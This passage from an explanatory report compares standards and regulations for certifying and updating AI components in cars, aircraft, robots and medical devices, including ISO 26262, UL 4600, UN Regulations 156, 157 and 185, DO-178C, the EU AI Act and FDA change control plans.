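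The order barred the cars from one context but still allowed them on city streets, much as would be recommended under dynamic certification. Waymo then issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem but was still developing the remedy when it announced the recalls.

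## What current standards and regulations cover

No federal rule required Waymo to get approval before installing its June software fix, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A carmaker with a European type-approval would first have had to determine whether such a fix affected anything the authority had approved. The extent of outside review in a recertification therefore depends on where the car is sold. The technical process, from hazard analysis to safety manuals, comes mostly from voluntary standards.

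### Voluntary standards and binding rules

A standard from ISO, IEC or UL is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. Carmakers often require ISO 26262 in their suppliers' contracts, and an approval authority may accept conformity with it as evidence, but a car can be legal without it.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognise certain standards as an acceptable means of complying with the law, but do not require firms to follow them. A firm may use another method if it convinces the authority that the method is as good.

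The United Nations issues two kinds of vehicle rule. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is a template that countries can choose to put into their own law.

Approving a component is also different from approving a system. A certificate that a radar meets ISO 26262 covers only the radar, under the assumptions in its safety manual, and does not permit anyone to sell a car that uses it.

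### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how easily people could control the situation, and how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (exposure). Together, the ratings give an integrity level from A to D, and D has the strictest requirements.

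The exposure rating is an assumption about the environment. The standard's guidance puts situations that take up 1–10% of operating time in one class and those that take up more than 10% in the next. If a fault is dangerous only in rain and has the worst ratings for severity and controllability, the hazard gets level C in a region where it rains for 5% of the car's operating time and level D where it rains for 20%. A supplier's evidence for level C is not enough in the rainier region.

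ISO 26262 requires firms to analyze the impact of modifying a product or putting it into a new environment, and to monitor safety incidents in the field. It does not require them to keep measuring operating conditions, such as how often it rains.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that come from the limits of a function or from foreseeable misuse, rather than from a malfunction. One example is a camera network that fails to detect an electric scooter even though it is working as built. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The clause on operation requires them to continue this search after release, so a conforming firm would have to review its analysis if near misses around scooters increased.

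ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to artificial intelligence in vehicles. It covers safety requirements for learned components, data collection and checking, testing, the assurance argument, and measures during operation. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must turn into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, specifies what the safety case for an autonomous product must address. It lists topics and common pitfalls, including ones specific to machine learning, and requires an independent assessment. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds linked to claims in the safety case. For the braking car, an indicator could be the share of vehicles ahead that are too narrow for the radar. A reading above the assumed 3% would show the claim is false before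 anyone is hurt.

A newer ISO document, ISO/TS 5083, covers automated driving systems as a whole. The draft's contents list includes a safety life cycle and a description of the safety case, which brings the ISO documents closer to UL 4600.

### UN rules on software updates and lane keeping

UN Regulation 156 governs vehicle software updates. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), and the European Union added it to its type-approval requirements. Before approving a vehicle type, an authority audits the manufacturer's procedures for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

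Before each update, the manufacturer must identify which other systems depend on the one it is changing, check that the update suits the vehicles that will receive it, and record whether the update affects anything covered by an approval. If it does, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. Otherwise, it can release the update without asking. The manufacturer therefore makes the first and often the only decision about whether anyone outside the company reviews the change.

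An identification number called the RXSWIN links the software to the approval. UL's *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79. Its number starts with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's code for that software version. A working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets the amended rule as requiring such a number for every approval assessed during an update, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system.

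These identification numbers are assigned by regulation rather than by module of the car. If one camera network serves both emergency braking and lane keeping, retraining it may affect two approvals and two numbers. In May 2026 a UN group set up a smaller group to work out how suppliers could get approvals for components under the rules on cybersecurity and updates. Whether the identification numbers should apply to components was still under discussion, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

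UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car within a lane while the driver does something else. It entered into force on the same day as Regulation 156 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. At first it allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, but the amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

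This regulation contains a numerical test of the kind that most documents on automated driving lack. As first adopted, it requires the car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in, provided that the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and that the time to collision exceeds

v/(2 · 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The 6 is a deceleration in m/s², and 0.35 is a delay in seconds. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the car has to avoid a collision whenever it has more than about 1.18 seconds. The braking car could do this on a dry road. At the 4 m/s² it manages on a wet road, it would need 1.6 seconds, so even this precise threshold includes an assumption about grip.

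Regulation 157 also requires manufacturers to ensure that the system detects and compensates for conditions that shorten its sensors' range, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. This is a direct legal duty to monitor an environmental assumption, but it covers only sensor range.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

A vote on 24 June 2026 established GTR No. 26 on automated driving systems (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). Its binding counterpart, UN Regulation 185, is still a draft. Countries can object until the end of January 2027, and under the UN notice the regulation will enter into force on the day it counts as adopted. In June, UN News expected this to take only about a month. The suppliers' association CLEPA gave a more accurate forecast of late 2026 or early 2027 in *Automated driving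 moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026).

Countries that follow the GTR have more freedom. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each party should start the process of adopting some or all of the GTR, and must give its reasons in writing if it finds that it cannot. China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The United States has chosen to update its voluntary guidance first. Its regulator is taking comments until July 2027 on possible chapters on topics including the safety case and work zones, according to a document at GlobalAutoRegs.

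Besides the safety case and in-service monitoring, both UN texts require audited safety management, credible test environments and a device that records safety-relevant data. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that under the draft GTR, manufacturers must investigate in-service incidents and use the findings to refine their hazard analysis. This requirement is close to a duty to correct assumptions that prove false.

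It is less clear when a manufacturer has to report such a finding. One proposal would change the official guidance on performance problems that affect a system's ability to drive within its declared operational design domain (ODD). According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would delete references to reduced safety margins and to exceeding thresholds for overall exposure to hazards. More near misses around scooters might count as a reduced safety margin, and without that reference the manufacturer would have to judge whether they were serious enough to report.

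Regulation 185 approves whole vehicles with regard to their driving systems. It does not yet let the maker of a driving system obtain a separate approval that several carmakers could use. In October 2026 the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency presented a paper on this option, called approval of a separate technical unit. They pointed to tyres, glazing and lamps, for which UN rules already divide responsibility between the supplier and the vehicle manufacturer. Separate approval of a driving system would allow independent audits and avoid repeating the assessment for each vehicle type.

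The paper also lists the difficulties: the requirements are hard to split, firms might withhold information from each other, and legal responsibility could become unclear. It suggests that the supplier and carmaker share the requirements for safety management and that testing still take place in vehicles. Even under this proposal, the authority would approve the driving system as a whole, and it would assess the camera firm's network only through evidence from the driving system's maker.

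The list of work for a second phase includes separate units, thresholds for system updates, and driving systems that consist of a single AI model. Draft amendments are due by January 2029. Japan has proposed identifying the problems with single-model systems, such as the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident, before deciding whether they need their own requirements. The United Kingdom has raised the possibility of new requirements for cars that do not receive expected remote support, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut.

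### Modular acceptance and software assurance in aviation

Aviation has the most developed procedure for accepting parts. DO-297, from 2005, divides the work on integrated modular avionics into six tasks:

1. acceptance of a module, such as a processor with its operating system
2. acceptance of an application that runs on it
3. acceptance of the assembled avionics system
4. integration into the aircraft
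5. changes to modules or applications
6. reuse of modules or applications

A firm can reuse its evidence from the first two DO-297 tasks on another aircraft if the new use stays within the module's stated limits. It must repeat the third and fourth tasks for each aircraft, and only the fourth leads to approval for flight. DO-297 has no task for re-examining the aircraft's operating environment, because the aircraft's own certification covers it.

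DO-178C, from 2011, covers the software itself. The most critical software has to meet all 71 of the standard's objectives, while software whose failure would have only minor effects has to meet 26. Developers trace each requirement through the design to the code and back, and show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly.

Neural networks fit these objectives badly. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a few images may exercise every line of it. Full coverage then provides almost no information about the millions of trained weights that determine whether the network recognises a runway. A developer also cannot trace an individual weight to the requirement it is supposed to meet.

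EASA has been working on a replacement for this part of the process. Its 2024 concept paper describes "learning assurance", in which developers show that the data cover the operational design domain, that training worked as intended, and that the network performs acceptably on data set aside for testing. The system should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified limits. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not those that act without human oversight. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

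Industry experts on a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a matching process standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Drafts of its first edition cover components that learn from labelled data before deployment and then stay fixed. Neither effort gives aircraft makers a way to get approval for a component that keeps learning in flight.

### Rules for robots

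IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010, is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 is based on it. A supplier can assess a part as a "compliant item" and provide a safety manual with the conditions for its use, much as a car supplier does for an element developed without a particular vehicle in mind. After a modification, the firm has to analyse the effects and return to whichever earlier stage is affected. In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that contains guidance but no requirements.

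Robots in the European Union must comply with the Machinery Directive of 2006 until 20 January 2027, when Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery replaces it. Under the new regulation, an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that comes from machine learning. Whether this includes a neural network that its maker froze before sale, such as one that stops a warehouse robot before it hits a worker, is open to argument. If such a network is excluded, it may not need independent assessment, even though its errors are just as dangerous as those of a network that keeps learning.

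The regulation also requires a learning machine to stay within its defined task and movement space and to keep records of its safety-related decisions for a year.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI safety components as high-risk if the law on the product requires independent assessment. Their makers would have to manage risks, check their data, declare how accurate the system is and monitor it after sale. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028. Under either timetable, they did not yet bind robot makers in December 2026. The duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the Commission has to take them into account when it writes rules under the laws for those sectors.

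None of these systems clearly covers delivery robots that use public streets. Draft Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and two categories of light vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) concluded that delivery robots and urban shuttles might need future vehicle categories.

### How the documents compare

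| Document and status in December 2026 | Can module evidence be reused? | Are learned components addressed? | Must environmental assumptions be monitored? | How are later changes approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018), voluntary | Yes, if the assumptions match | Not specifically | Only through safety incidents | Firm's own impact analysis |
| ISO 21448 (2022), voluntary | Not its subject | Through their performance limits | Yes, by looking for new hazards | Firm repeats the affected analysis |
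| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), voluntary | Yes, in line with ISO 26262 | Yes | Yes | Firm reassesses the component |
| UL 4600 (2023), voluntary | Yes, if the assumptions hold | Yes | Yes, with indicators linked to claims | Firm revises the safety case, with independent assessment |
| UN Regulation 156, binding where applied | Only the audit of update procedures | No | No | Authority, if the manufacturer finds that an approval is affected |
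| UN Regulation 157, binding where applied | No separate approval of parts | Not specifically | Yes, for sensor range | Authority extends the approval |
| Draft UN Regulation 185, not in force | No separate approval of driving systems yet | Permitted, without specific rules | Yes, through monitoring in service | Authority; thresholds under discussion |
| GTR No. 26, for countries to adopt | Depends on national law | Permitted, without specific rules | Yes, through monitoring in service | Depends on national law |
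| DO-297 (2005), recognised by authorities | Yes, within stated limits | No | No | Separate task, then aircraft approval |
| DO-178C (2011), recognised by authorities | Yes, after analysis of the new use | No | No | Impact analysis, then aircraft rules |
| EASA and SAE/EUROCAE work on learning, proposals and drafts | Partly | Yes, if training ends before use | Yes, under EASA's concept paper | Existing aircraft rules |
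| IEC 61508 (2010), voluntary | Yes, with a safety manual | Hardly | Partly, through records of operation | Firm's own impact analysis |
| EU Machinery Regulation, applies from January 2027 | Yes, for safety components | Yes, if "self-evolving" | No, but decisions must be recorded | New assessment after substantial unplanned changes |
| EU AI Act, duties for products not yet applicable | Partly, through supplier agreements | Yes | Yes, after sale | New assessment, unless the change was planned |

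Monitoring is the weakest column for the braking car. The voluntary standards that deal best with scooters and rain have no legal force of their own. The binding rule on updates is triggered by a change to the software, so it does not apply when only the street has changed.

### What is actually missing

Engineers and researchers often argue, with some justification, that existing standards do not fit autonomous machines. Their complaint combines several problems that have different remedies.

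Standards rarely prohibit AI outright. Part 3 of IEC 61508 comes closest. Its list of software architecture techniques marks the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at the three higher integrity levels, though a firm may still use the technique if it justifies the choice to the assessor. The entry does not cover other uses of AI, such as a neural network that detects people in camera images. DO-178C does not mention neural networks, but a firm that cannot trace a network's weights to requirements will fail some objectives at the higher levels. This has much the same effect as a ban until the authority accepts another method.

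More often, the rules set a requirement without giving a method. Regulation 156 requires a manufacturer to identify the systems that depend on an update but does not explain how. One carmaker could search a complete record of contracts for every guarantee that relies on the camera, while another might ask a few engineers in a meeting, and both could show the auditor a procedure. The draft Regulation 185 has a similar problem. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some of the draft's requirements have no specific provisions for assessing them and that some of its assessment provisions match no requirement.

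None of the documents in the table gives a general rule for combining a proof about the controller with test statistics about the camera and a supplier's promise about the brakes. UL 4600 requires a sound argument that connects them, and the draft UN rules require claims, arguments and evidence. The carmaker and the assessor still have to settle whether a particular calculation, such as the union bound, is good enough.

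Standards set acceptance thresholds mainly for hardware. At level D, ISO 26262 gives a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. It has no equivalent target for a neural network that overlooks a pedestrian while running on a working processor. ISO 21448 requires acceptance criteria for that case, but the developer chooses them. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

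Draft Regulation 185 compares a driving system with a competent and careful human driver. The proposed guidance treats this driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. Two carmakers could therefore set different failure rates for the same road. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, argue that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need a common understanding of safety and risk to communicate and to set expectations. That understanding is harder to reach when each manufacturer interprets the threshold separately.

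Better measurements would help, but someone would still have to decide how many dangerous readings per thousand miles are too many. The European Commission tested possible safety indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, which means that in about 88% of random pairs of a crash and a stretch of normal driving, the indicator gave the crash the more dangerous reading.

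Other gaps exist because the documents deliberately leave some duties to the integrator, such as checking a radar's assumptions against the real car. No standard could do this check, because the result depends on the particular vehicle, but the integrator may lack the information it needs. The AI Act is unusual in requiring the maker of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. The Act does not place this duty on the camera firm and the carmaker, because cars fall under their own sector's law.

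### The case for leaving methods open

Those who write goal-based rules would reply that many of these gaps are intentional. A rule that prescribed today's best test for camera networks could be out of date within a few years, and manufacturers might tune their networks to pass the test. The mandate for the second phase of the UN work requires proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral. CLEPA welcomes this approach because it lets suppliers support different functions and vehicle designs. Regulation 157 shows the drawback of specific rules, since it had to be amended before a lane-keeping system could drive at normal motorway speeds.

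This is a good answer to the complaint about missing methods if the assessor can tell a good method from a poor one. Experience so far suggests that authorities need more than the goals. After adopting its 2022 rules for driverless vehicles, the European Commission published an interpretation document in 2024, an addendum on safety management and remote operation in early 2025, and then a second addendum (European Commission, 2025). The UN guidance received nearly 60 change requests at one meeting in July 2026. It is due for adoption in March 2027, so Regulation 185 could be in force for more than a month before authorities have agreed guidance on how to apply it.

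The answer is weaker for thresholds, because a regulator can leave the method open and still set the threshold, as Regulation 157 does for vehicles that cut in. If the regulator leaves both open, the manufacturer has a say in how safe its own product has to be. China plans more detailed national standards, which suggests it does not intend to rely on general goals alone.

### Approving changes in advance

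Regulators of medical devices have tried to solve a problem that carmakers share, which is that an AI product may need frequent updates while each new approval takes months. A law of December 2022 lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under this guidance, a plan has three parts:

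- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, performance tests with pass marks, and the release of updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including their effects on each other

If the manufacturer follows the authorised plan, it can release the changes it lists without a new application. Other changes go through the normal procedure. The device must also keep its intended use, so the plan cannot cover turning a tool for reading chest X-rays into one for brain scans.

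Much of this would suit the camera network. The carmaker and the camera firm could ask an authority to approve future retraining on images of narrow vehicles, as long as the network's design, 100-millisecond processing time and 5-metre error limit stay the same. The plan could require each new version's contract to refine the old one, which would rule out a version that needs brighter light, however accurate it is. Because the contracts don't cover some effects, the protocol would also need tests of the assembled car, a gradual release to the fleet and a way to return to the previous version.

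The pass marks have to allow for repeated attempts. Suppose a version passes if it detects 3,000 scooters without a miss. A version that misses 0.1% of scooters, which is just too many, would pass about 5% of the time. If the camera firm submits 12 such versions in a year and tests each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

To keep the yearly chance at 5%, each version would have to pass a test with about 5,500 scooters. Reusing the same test images would be worse, because developers gradually learn what they contain. An authority that approves a plan therefore also has to approve the number of attempts and the source of new test data.

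European law also treats planned changes differently from unplanned ones. Under the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not require a new assessment if the provider planned them and the first assessment covered them. Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. Neither law describes a change plan in as much detail as the FDA's guidance.

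In aviation, EASA lets approved design organisations classify changes and approve minor ones themselves, under procedures the agency has accepted. A Dutch proposal of October 2026 would move the UN rules in this direction. It describes a management system for AI that would cover data, development, testing, change control and monitoring, so that updated models would not need re-approval. The authority would then judge the quality of the firm's procedures. Under a change plan, it would also know which changes to expect and which results would stop them. This gives the authority considerably more to check when a component's behaviour can change unexpectedly after retraining.

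Some features of the medical scheme would not transfer well to cars. One manufacturer is usually responsible for a medical device, while the camera firm and the carmaker would each hold part of the evidence for the network. A doctor can often question a doubtful result before treating the patient, but nobody checks a distance estimate before the car brakes. An update may also reach thousands of cars in one night and put at risk people who never chose to use them.

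A change plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer makes. The camera firm can plan to retrain its network for scooters, but neither firm decides when a city will rebuild a straight road as a bend. For such changes, the approval would need to limit where the car may drive and require monitoring of whether those limits still make sense, as in dynamic certification. The plan could then specify in advance which restriction, such as a lower speed on the affected roads, applies while the carmaker gathers new evidence.
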